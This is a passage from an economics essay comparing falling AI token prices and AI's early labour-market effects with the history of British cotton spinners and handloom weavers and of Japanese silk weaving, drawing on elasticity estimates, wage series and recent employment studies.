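Sales figures reveal an elasticity only if nothing but the price has changed, and in AI nearly everything else changed too. Models could do things in November that they couldn't do in January, so buyers would have wanted more tokens even at January's prices. Economists call this a shift in demand. If S is the size of that shift, p the price and ε the elasticity, then the quantity bought is

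q = S × p^(−ε)

and a rise in q could come from either part. OpenRouter's price fell to about a sixth of its January level, and use rose 52-fold. Here is how that 52 divides up under three guesses about the elasticity:

| Assumed elasticity | Growth from the lower price | Growth from the shift in demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5-fold | 21-fold |
| 1 | 6.2-fold | 8.4-fold |
| 2 | 38-fold | 1.4-fold |

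Each row multiplies out to about 52, so the totals can't tell an elasticity of 0.5 from one of 2.

Agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 19 percent in December 2025 to 79 percent in November 2026, and in October the average agent's request was 24 times as long as a human's. Buyers have also been moving to more capable models. The intelligence score of the median token in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to an article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

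Agents also lower the average price per token without anyone cutting prices. Suppose new input costs 80 cents per million tokens and cached input costs 10 cents. Reading a million tokens once costs 80 cents. If an agent then rereads the same text nine times from the cache, that costs another 90 cents. Token use is now ten times as high, spending has roughly doubled, and the average price has fallen by 79 percent. Someone who saw only the totals would calculate an elasticity of about 1.5, although no listed price has changed.

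This probably explains why the elasticity measure that EconoTimes reports for OpenRouter fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. The rush into agents in the spring probably made the earlier figure far too high, since customers are unlikely to have become that much less sensitive to price in six months. If demand was still growing in the autumn for reasons other than price, the true elasticity was below 1.

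A temporary discount is a cleaner test of how price affects demand, because the model stays the same. OpenAI cut the prices of two models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, while use of a sister model that stayed at its list price rose only 10 percent. But the discounted models took most of their gain in share from other companies' models. A Cheshire salt maker who undercut his rivals would also have sold far more salt without anyone in England eating more of it.

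The most careful estimate for the market as a whole comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025). In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, they found short-run elasticities "just above one," which they called preliminary. At an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price would raise spending by about 7 percent. Dubach suggests that fixed budgets might keep the elasticity close to 1. If the price drops tenfold, a bank that has approved $2 million for AI contract review will review ten times as many contracts and still spend $2 million. Rogelberg reports a similar budget limit at Uber, which used up its AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. The response could be larger over several years, as firms redesign their work around cheap tokens.

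### Whether buyers get the savings

Cotton mills passed their savings on to buyers because anyone could open a mill once Arkwright's patent lapsed. Open-weight models create similar competition in AI, because their developers publish the trained model and any company can run it and sell the output. Those sellers compete on price, so they can't charge much more than their computing costs. Gundlach and colleagues use the prices of these models to separate the effect of better technology from that of competition. They attribute about a threefold fall in price a year to better algorithms, and the rest of the decline to cheaper hardware and shrinking margins.

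The market has also become less concentrated. Du measures this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent, though the market still has a few large sellers. Du also points to the reasoning model o1, which OpenAI sold at $15 per million input tokens until the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its own reasoning model for 55 cents. The two models weren't identical, but such a large price gap suggests that much of the $15 was profit.

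Customers have moved to open models quickly. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, quotes Demirer and colleagues as finding that open models held under 30 percent of tokens in the 2025 data, despite being about 90 percent cheaper at equal measured intelligence. By the week of 23 November 2026, open models had 78 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending there, so a closed token cost around ten times as much as an open one on average. Large companies have moved much less. Dubach cites a survey in which open models handled 19 percent of their tokens and received 4 percent of their spending.

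Competition is strong for ordinary work, and buyers at the frontier still pay a premium, but that premium doesn't necessarily produce a profit. Citing the company's securities filing, Fortune (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing that quarter, including computing for research. The loss was about 3 percent of revenue, so customers as a group paid nearly the full cost of what the company did that quarter, but the business was less profitable than Samuel Greg's cotton mill.

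The filing also lists about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing, which equals thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. By Dubach's count, five big technology companies spent another $560 billion on capital projects, largely data centres, in the first three quarters of 2026. Over the same period token prices fell, partly because of a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, while rents for AI chips rose. Token prices may for now have fallen by more than the technology has cut costs, as salt prices did when the Cheshire makers sold below cost. A merger like the Salt Union's might push prices back up, but the merged company would face competition from open-weight models from the start.

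### Closer to cloth than to table salt, so far

Over most of 2025 and 2026, AI spending behaved like spending on cotton cloth or lighting in the nineteenth century, when use grew faster than prices fell. Spending on English salt, by contrast, fell sharply after the tax cut of 1823. The autumn of 2026 could be when Bessen's elasticity drops below 1 and total AI spending starts to shrink.

A few flat months are weak evidence that demand has stopped responding to price. British spending on light rose for most of a century before it began to fall. Most of OpenRouter's customers are developers, who switch models easily, and Ramp's data cover only the firms that use its service. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, while spending by Ramp's customers was flat. Anthropic's growth had slowed from 144 percent the quarter before, but a 47 percent increase would be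 unlikely if demand had stopped responding to price.

Demand may develop differently for different kinds of AI output. People may already have as many short summaries and form letters as they want, in which case lower prices would add little demand, as with salt for cooking. Agents that write software for hours at a time are a newer use, more like salt for roads or for making chlorine, and nobody knows yet how much of that work companies will buy. Token totals combine both kinds of use, so they don't show how demand for each is changing.

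## What happened to the spinners and weavers

Machines took over spinning about fifty years before they took over weaving. When home spinning disappeared, many of the women and children who did it found nothing to replace it. Cheap machine-spun yarn then gave handloom weavers some of the best pay in working-class Britain for about two decades, before their earnings collapsed too.

### The hand spinners

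Before the machines, spinning wool, flax and cotton probably employed more people in Britain than any other work except farming. Schneider puts the number at about 700,000 around 1770, or 8 percent of the population, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. Spinning may have occupied up to a fifth of women and children, according to *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023). Humphries and Schneider cite a much higher estimate, 1.18 to 1.38 million spinners in the 1770s. Historians get such figures by dividing the yarn Britain must have made by the amount one spinner made, so a lower estimate of each spinner's output gives a higher number of spinners.

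Spinning paid badly. Humphries and Schneider collected about 2,500 records and reports of spinners' pay from the late sixteenth to the early nineteenth century, and most spinners earned 3 or 4 pence a day. That was around a quarter of a farm labourer's wage in the 1760s. One spinner, Widow Watson, brought the Essex clothier Thomas Griggs 63 pounds of yarn over 32 weeks in 1758 and 1759. One of his account books shows an official rate of about 10 pence a pound, but he actually paid just over 7, because he deducted more when trade was slack. At 7 pence a pound she would have made about 14 pence a week, a farm labourer's wage for one day.

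Allen had assumed that a good spinner earned 8 pence a day in the mid-eighteenth century, a wage high enough to make a spinning machine worth inventing. In *Spinning their Wheels* (2018), he replies that a "sturdy, hardworking" woman earned this for a full day's work. He thinks the typical spinner worked 40 percent of full time and so earned 3.2 pence a day, which is close to what Humphries and Schneider found.

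The two sides therefore roughly agree on what most spinners earned, but not on how many hours they worked. The output of married and single spinners in the records differed by at most 25 percent, which Humphries and Schneider take as a sign that both groups worked full time. Allen answers that both groups may have worked part time. He also objects that many of the records come from workhouses and spinning schools, whose spinners were either too poor to support themselves or still learning. Humphries and Schneider reply that nobody knows how many spinners were sturdy and hardworking.

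The records rarely include hours worked, so historians may never settle the question. The answer matters for explaining the inventions, but less for judging what the spinners lost. Allen agrees that they earned little, and calls their job losses the first example of mass technological unemployment.

Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider compares local reports. Around 1770 the farming writer Arthur Young recorded spinning in more than half of the places he described, and women could find work nearly everywhere. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief published parishes' answers to questions about local work. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 percent reported none. Among the places Schneider could match across the two surveys, more than 40 percent had spinning in Young's time, and none reported it in the 1830s.

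Some parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked. But farms growing crops also needed fewer workers in these decades, so machines were not the only cause of the shortage of work.

The account from Lancashire is different. After riots against spinning machines in 1779, workers there stopped trying to keep them out. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who explained that growing trade soon absorbed anyone who lost work, often into weaving. Both accounts can be true, because Lancashire spinners lived near the new jobs and those in Suffolk villages did not.

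Humphries and Schneider estimate that factory spinning paid about twice as much as hand spinning had. But the early mills were often beside remote rivers, and many owners staffed them with orphans from poorhouses. Even in 1851, less than 1 percent of the population worked in jobs that the new machines had directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

Spinning had often brought in over a third of a poor family's income. When this work disappeared, many women came to depend on men whose wages had not yet risen enough to support a family. Parliament held an inquiry into the machines in 1780, the same year a booklet proposed taxing them, but took no action. Humphries and Schneider think later historians overlooked the spinners because they worked at home, often alongside other jobs, and warn that part-time workers who lose work to AI could be as easy to miss.

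### The weavers' boom and collapse

Spinning mills made so much yarn that merchants competed for people to weave it. Around 1770 a cotton weaver earned about 70 percent of a building labourer's wage. Allen calculates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned, on average, 93 percent more than they would have at that ratio, which works out at about a third more than a building labourer. Weaving took little time to learn and a loom cost little, so people poured into the trade, as Allen's estimates show:

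| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | none | none | 37,000 |
| 1792 | very little | very few | 95,000 |
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

The average handloom weaver's weekly earnings fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy. The average across the four foods fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds by the early 1820s. The committee was responding to weavers' petitions, which may have exaggerated their poverty, but the Hammonds found similar accounts from people with no sympathy for the weavers.

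Most of the fall in handloom weavers' pay came before power looms were common. Acemoglu and Johnson calculate that the average cotton worker earned 150 pence a week in 1815, when factory workers earned about 120. There were about two handloom weavers for each factory worker, so the weavers must have averaged roughly 165 pence. More than half of the fall in their pay up to 1820 had happened by 1815, when power looms wove only about 5 percent of British cotton cloth. By 1820, when power looms wove 10 percent, about 85 percent of the fall between 1806 and 1830 had happened.

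Overcrowding explains more of the early fall in pay. The number of weavers rose by 30 percent between 1806 and 1820, adding cloth to a market that war and trade blockades disrupted for part of that time. When merchants cut the rate per piece, weavers worked longer to make up the money, which put more cloth on sale. By the 1830s they reportedly worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

The spinning mills first raised weavers' pay by making yarn cheap, but later helped to lower it, because many of the people crowding into weaving were spinners the mills had displaced. People whom AI displaces could lower pay in the same way in jobs that AI can't do.

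The power loom may have held down the price of the coarse cloths it wove best by 1820, but it mattered more afterwards, when it ended any chance of a recovery. By mid-century, building labourers earned three to four times as much as handloom weavers.

### Why the weavers stayed

In 1820 about 11,000 people worked in power-loom weaving, and they made a tenth of the cloth. At that rate, roughly 110,000 factory workers could have made all of it. Even if the mills had hired only handloom weavers, more than half of the 240,000 weavers would not have found a job there.

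Mills mostly hired women and children, whom managers could pay less and found easier to control. Weavers could not easily move to other trades either. Machines already did the spinning, miners in Northumberland earned about the same in 1822 as in 1800, and the enclosure of common land had made it harder to go back to farming.

Some weavers also disliked the factory. At home they chose their own hours, worked beside their families, and could talk or sing. The historian E. P. Thompson wrote that a man who entered the mill became a servant or "hand". Another historian, David Landes, attributed the weavers' persistence to obstinacy.

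Before 1820, the shortage of factory jobs is enough to explain why handloom weavers stayed at their looms. In the 1820s it explains less, because power looms increased sevenfold by 1832 while the number of handloom weavers fell by only 5 percent. By then factory workers earned more than handloom weavers, so the weavers' independence, their age and the mills' preference for women and teenagers must have mattered more. Many families probably adjusted by sending their children to the mills while the father stayed at his loom.

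### Petitions, Luddites and the state

Cotton weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage, and the House of Commons rejected a bill for one in 1808. The Luddites, whose name is now used for anyone who dislikes new technology, started in another trade. In 1811 framework knitters in Nottinghamshire began smashing the frames on which they made stockings. They did not object to the frame itself, a hand-driven machine their trade had used for about two hundred years.

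The knitters' letters, some signed in the name of the mythical Ned Ludd, objected to how certain employers used the knitting frame. These employers knitted wide sheets of cloth, cut them up and sewed them into cheap stockings that soon fell apart. They also hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, cut piece rates and sometimes paid in goods instead of money. The knitters wanted employers to go back to the trade's old rules, and often spared the frames of those who followed them.

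In Yorkshire, the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, objected to the shearing frame because it did their job. In Lancashire in April 1812, when bread was very expensive, crowds attacked power-loom mills at Middleton and Westhoughton.

The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected areas, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, three of them for murdering a mill owner. The House of Lords rejected a bill to regulate the knitting trade. In 1813 and 1814 Parliament repealed the old laws on wages and apprenticeship that many workers had wanted the courts to enforce.

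Workers had few other ways to press their case. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned unions, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. In August 1819 about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand reform of Parliament. Cavalry charged the crowd and killed up to 18 of them, according to Knowable Magazine.

### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1819 David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In it he said that his opinion had changed considerably, and that machines that raise a country's net income may also "render the population redundant".

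In his main example, an employer spends £13,000 a year on wages, his workers produce goods worth £15,000, and he keeps £2,000 as profit. One year he has half of the workers build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 from the goods, which leaves £5,500 for wages. He is no poorer, but he can employ fewer than half as many people.

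Ricardo's example depends on the owner paying for the machine with money that would otherwise have gone to wages. Ricardo admitted that new machines usually arrive gradually and that owners often pay for them from new savings. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because he thought investors would then take their money abroad. The economic historian Joel Mokyr reads the chapter as saying that higher productivity would bring more saving and, eventually, more demand for workers.

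Nobody knows exactly why Ricardo changed his mind. The economist John Barton had sent him a similar argument in 1817, and Ricardo had rejected it. Acemoglu and Johnson think events persuaded him, since he sat on the parliamentary committee on poor relief while the weavers' earnings were collapsing. That is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and Ricardo's example is not about weaving.

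### When machines raise pay

Acemoglu and Johnson start from the difference between average and marginal productivity. Suppose a mill has 100 looms and 50 weavers, who run two each. Average productivity, the cloth made per weaver, is far higher than in a cottage. Marginal productivity, the extra cloth one more weaver would add, is close to zero because a fifty-first weaver would have no loom to run. Employers decide whom to hire and what to pay based on this extra output, so a machine can raise average productivity without raising wages.

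In their framework, automation first displaces the workers whose task the machine takes over, but other changes can offset that loss. If the product becomes cheap and sells well, employers may need more people for the steps that machines can't do, as happened in weaving when yarn became cheap. When power looms arrived, no such step remained on a large scale because machines already did the spinning, and cheaper cloth created little work in other trades.

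New tasks are the stronger remedy. From about 1850 the railways and heavy industry needed people to design, repair and maintain machines and to keep records, and wages grew along with profits. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers also needed enough power to claim a share. Mill owners in the same area agreed not to hire anyone who had quit a rival mill, and the government did not use the Combination Acts against the owners. Later in the century more men could vote and unions could bargain.

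The framework fits weaving's switch from boom to misery quite well. But it explains less about the years before 1815, when pay fell steeply although hardly any power looms were in use. The growing number of weavers matters more in those years, and a union could have helped only if it had also limited entry to the trade.

### Wages across Britain

Cotton weavers were a small part of the workforce, so their losses don't settle whether British workers as a whole gained. Historians have argued for decades about average real wages, partly because they use different pay records and partly because they correct for inflation with different prices. Acemoglu and Johnson report four estimates of the total rise between 1770 and 1833:

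| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1770–1833 | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Farm wages, using Allen's prices | 8% | 0.1% |
| Farm wages, using Gregory Clark's prices | 13% | 0.2% |
| Charles Feinstein's wages for all workers | 21% | 0.3% |
| Clark's wages for all workers | 40% | 0.5% |

Even the highest estimate shows slow wage growth by modern standards. Wages rose little if at all until well into the 1810s on Clark's figures, and stayed flat until the middle or late 1820s on Feinstein's or Allen's. Economists largely agree that pay grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s. The optimists and pessimists differ by only ten or fifteen years on when the rise began, though that was a large part of a working life at the time.

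Allen calls this period of slow wage growth "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester in the 1840s. By his estimate, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by 12 percent, so most of the gain went to the owners of capital. After 1840 wages began to catch up. Bad harvests and war made prices jump during these decades, so the result depends on which starting and ending years are used.

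Wage series of this kind usually follow men's pay, which leaves out the income families lost from spinning. A family that lost this income could fail to gain even when the man's wage was rising. Suppose a farm labourer earned 14 pence a day around 1770 and his wife earned 3.5 pence by spinning, for a total of 17.5 pence. If his real wage then rose by 21 percent, as on Feinstein's estimate, he would earn about 17 pence by 1833. If she had found no other work, the family would be slightly worse off than before. On Clark's estimate of 40 percent, he would earn 19.6 pence and the family would be 12 percent better off. On the lowest estimate, it would be about 14 percent poorer. Many wives did find some other work, and some families had never spun, so the example doesn't represent the average family.

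### Indian spinners and weavers

Britain's new mill jobs did not help Indian workers who lost their customers to British cloth. Parliament banned most calico from the British market in 1721, and by the 1810s it taxed Indian calicoes at well over half their value. British machines then made cloth cheap enough to win customers in other countries, where Parliament's taxes didn't apply.

Between 1814 and 1835, Britain's imports of Indian cotton cloth fell from about 1.27 million pieces to 300,000, while its exports of cotton cloth to India rose from under 1 million yards to about 52 million. India's duties on British cloth were very low because the East India Company, not an Indian government, set them.

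Fifty-two million yards was only about a quarter of a yard per person in India, so most Indians still wore local cloth in the 1830s. Weavers who made fine cloth for export, such as the muslin weavers of Dacca, suffered first. British cloth took much more of the Indian market later in the century, when railways carried it inland. The historian Amiya Bagchi compared a British survey of part of Bihar from around 1810 with the census of 1901, and found that the share of people living from industry had more than halved. Other historians doubt that the two counts measured the same thing.

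Hand spinners probably lost more than weavers, since machine-made yarn replaced their work but gave weavers a cheaper material. Low wages also helped India's handlooms compete with machines for far longer than Britain's did. The Indian handloom census of 2019–20 still counted about 3.5 million workers.

### Power looms in Japan

Most evidence on British weavers is averages for the whole trade, which can't show what happened inside a mill that bought power looms. Japan has better records. *Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Market Dynamics* (Kawaguchi, Okazaki and Zhu, 2025) follows 1,317 silk-weaving factories in Fukui Prefecture between 1904 and 1914. The number of power looms there rose from almost none to over 7,000, mostly because electricity arrived.

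The researchers compared each factory before and after it adopted power looms with factories in the same town or village that still used handlooms. This removes the effects of lasting differences between factories and of anything that affected a whole village, such as a bad year for silk. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and their employment and pay had moved roughly in parallel before the looms arrived.

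The adopting factories did not cut the number of women weavers, which averaged about 21 per factory. They employed about 50 percent more men, mainly mechanics, and daily pay rose by around 10 percent for both men and women. The women now refilled thread, tied broken ends and watched two or more looms, work that used much of the skill they already had.

The gain in pay was small given that output per worker had at least doubled. The weavers mostly came from nearby villages with few other employers, and factory owners tried to stop one another from poaching them. Kawaguchi and colleagues conclude that the owners could keep most of the benefit.

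The results for the whole industry were worse for jobs. Women's employment fell by 20 to 30 percent while average real wages rose by more than 20 percent. *Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Local Labor Market* (2024), an earlier version of the study, compared areas instead of factories. Where power looms spread, women's employment fell by 19 percent, and average pay rose by 13 percent for women and 31 percent for men. Much of the job loss came from the closure of factories that paid little and produced little. These closures also raised the average wage without raising anyone's pay, because the lowest-paid jobs no longer counted in it.

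A single factory that doubles its output can sell the extra silk by taking customers from its neighbours. When the whole industry doubles its output, it can sell the extra only if buyers want much more silk, which again depends on the elasticity of demand.

The figures also leave out weavers at home and in workshops with fewer than ten workers, who made up over half of Fukui's weavers in the mid-1900s. If they lost work as power looms spread, the total loss was larger than the figures show. Most factory weavers were under 25 and stayed for less than five years, so owners could often shrink the workforce by not replacing those who left. British handloom weavers were often men with families, and few could leave the trade so easily.

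Studies of AI can have the same problem as the first comparison in Fukui. If firms that adopt AI keep their staff while their competitors shrink or close, comparing the two groups will make AI look good for jobs even when the industry as a whole employs fewer people.

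## What AI has done to employment and pay so far

Many Lancashire spinners found work in weaving, a nearby trade that was growing because yarn had become cheap. The handloom weavers had no such trade to move into, and their pay collapsed. Up to the autumn of 2026, most people whose work AI can do had kept their jobs and their pay. The clearest losses were among young people whom employers did not hire, though economists disagree about how large those losses are and how much AI contributed to them.

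### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists call an occupation *exposed* to AI if a language model could do or speed up many of its tasks. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, and construction work is not.

Much of the argument started with evidence from ADP, a company that runs payroll for many American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow a fixed set of firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI and track employment in each group by age.

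Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

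The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them any faster than before.

The losses are also concentrated where people use AI to replace work. Anthropic's published data on how people use its model Claude distinguish requests to do a task outright from requests for help with it. Where requests to do the task outright were one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. Requests for help had no such link, and for workers in their forties they were associated with slightly faster growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from courses and textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and makes knowledge from experience more useful.

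### How much of the gap AI caused

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. The gap looks smaller in some of their checks.

Employment in occupations exposed to AI boomed early in the pandemic. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall could be the end of the boom, but relative employment was back at its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, and the other 17 points came later.

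Education makes more difference. Many exposed jobs require a degree, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of the people now applying for them. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percent to 9 percent. This correction may go too far, because if AI replaces what people learn at university, then needing a degree is part of what makes a job exposed.

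The biggest doubt is whether ADP's clients represent the country. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 percent in the payroll data but only 2.2 percent in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller estimate's margin of error includes zero. If the survey is right, the payroll data overstated the national gap about sixfold, at least up to 2024.

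Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, ran a more direct test in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces about their chatbot use, covering eleven exposed occupations such as accounting, customer support and software development. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024 the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

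That is good evidence that firms adopting chatbots had not replaced their junior staff by 2024, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect at all. As with the silk factories in Fukui, comparing adopters with non-adopters misses whatever affects both, such as a decision to put off hiring because AI is expected to improve. Even in the comparison group, workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had used one on the job. The records also stop before companies began using agents on a large scale.

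Some Danish workers resemble the spinners who moved into weaving. Chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. Too few workers switched to raise average earnings.

### The national figures

It is hard to find any effect of AI on total employment in the United States. The Budget Lab at Yale University found no "discernible disruption" in the labour market 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to TechRepublic's *Study: ChatGPT Hasn't Upended the US Job Market…Yet*. In October 2026 the lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

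Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the summer of 2026, which they thought might be the first with enough AI at work to affect new graduates. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who say they want a job but are missing from the official rate added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate. The 2026 increase in this broader rate was still not statistically significant.

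Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, compared occupations and got a different result: unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations aren't losing or leaving jobs faster, but they take longer to find new ones, which fits the payroll data. Fairlie and Wu also compared occupations and found some sign of higher unemployment where people can work remotely. They reported no such link for AI, but three months of survey answers from a small group could easily miss a moderate effect.

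Slow hiring can add up to a large loss of jobs without any layoffs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5 percent) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. That shortfall reflects everything that has happened since 2019, including higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree, so AI might account for most of it or none.

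### Why head counts can mislead

The number of handloom weavers was still rising when their pay collapsed, so a government that tracked only employment would have thought the trade was thriving.

Average pay can also mislead. In Fukui it rose partly because the worst-paying factories closed, and it can rise inside a single firm when low-paid workers leave. Suppose a firm employs five juniors on $50,000 and five seniors on $100,000, so the average is $75,000. If three juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to almost $86,000, though nobody has had a raise.

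Brynjolfsson and colleagues dealt with this by looking separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Stayers' real base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, and starting pay for young hires had no clear link to exposure. The differences in pay were small compared with the gap in employment. But base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which add the most to pay in the highly paid exposed jobs.

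In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025. In the occupations where people use AI most, they found no effect on employment but a 6.7 percent decline in "real wage growth" after 2023, which is closer to what happened to the weavers. They put the lost income at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7 percent of a $72,000 salary, so the reported decline probably means that pay itself was 6.7 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

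They report a decline of 24.3 percent for service workers. A loss that large in about two years should stand out in payroll records, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in pay at any level of exposure. The service-worker figure is therefore hard to believe, which makes the 6.7 percent less convincing too.

Some of the pay losses may fall on people who never got the job they trained for. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares college majors. Among new graduates from the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. A computing graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't counted in the statistics on programmers' pay, so programmers' wages can hold steady while people who would have become programmers earn much less.

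| Source | Workers | Employment | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22–25 in exposed US jobs, to June 2026 | 19% below less exposed peers | Little difference in base pay |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users, to December 2024 | No effect on hours above 2% | No effect above 2% |
| Edlich and Slok | US occupations that use AI most, to 2025 | No detectable effect | 6.7% lower |
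| *Graduating into Disruption* | New US graduates from the most exposed majors | 5 points lower | 13% lower |

### Call centres

Answering customers' questions is one of the jobs chatbots do best. Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

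In the Philippines, where call centres are a major employer, contact centres and related office services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to industry association figures reported in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The association has cut its 2028 target for the wider outsourcing industry from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million, but reaching 2.14 million would still require growth of about 4 percent a year, slightly faster than in 2025.

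Both reports can be right. Revelio's decline began in high-income countries, and companies there may be sending more of the remaining work to lower-wage countries, as clothing companies did with sewing. In *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg reports that overseas call-centre employment is still growing fast and quotes Slok, who credits AI with the expansion. The two counts also cover different workers, since the Philippine total includes other outsourced office work. That total comes from an association with an interest in reporting growth. In middle-income countries as a group, Revelio finds that call-centre jobs have stalled or declined since ChatGPT's release, while other white-collar work has kept growing.

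A fairly small gain in productivity could explain the whole global decline. The Straits Times cites research in which AI assistance helped support workers solve 15 percent more problems per hour. In Bessen's model, a 15 percent gain everywhere would cut employment by 5.3 percent if the elasticity of demand were about 0.6. The real process is more complicated, because some centres have gained more than others and chatbots handle some questions without any worker.

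In middle-income countries, the number of jobs related to call-centre work is growing, but most people who leave call centres don't get one. Revelio finds that 10.8 percent of those who change jobs move into technical support, customer success, software or data, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

### Software developers

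In 2023, AI systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems in a set of software engineering tests, and in 2024 they solved 71.7 percent. In experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company between 2022 and 2024, developers with an AI assistant that suggested code completed about a quarter more tasks. The tools have improved a lot since those experiments. A developer's output is harder to measure than cloth, because a yard of cloth is nearly always useful, while a thousand lines of code may only give colleagues more to check.

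Hiring has been weak, and *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that the number of American payroll jobs in computer systems design has fallen since its peak in late 2022. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, interest rates rose in 2022, and a tax change that year stopped firms from deducting the full cost of developing software immediately. Any of these could have slowed hiring without AI. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, the employment gap among young workers was almost unchanged, so a slump in technology can't explain all of that gap.

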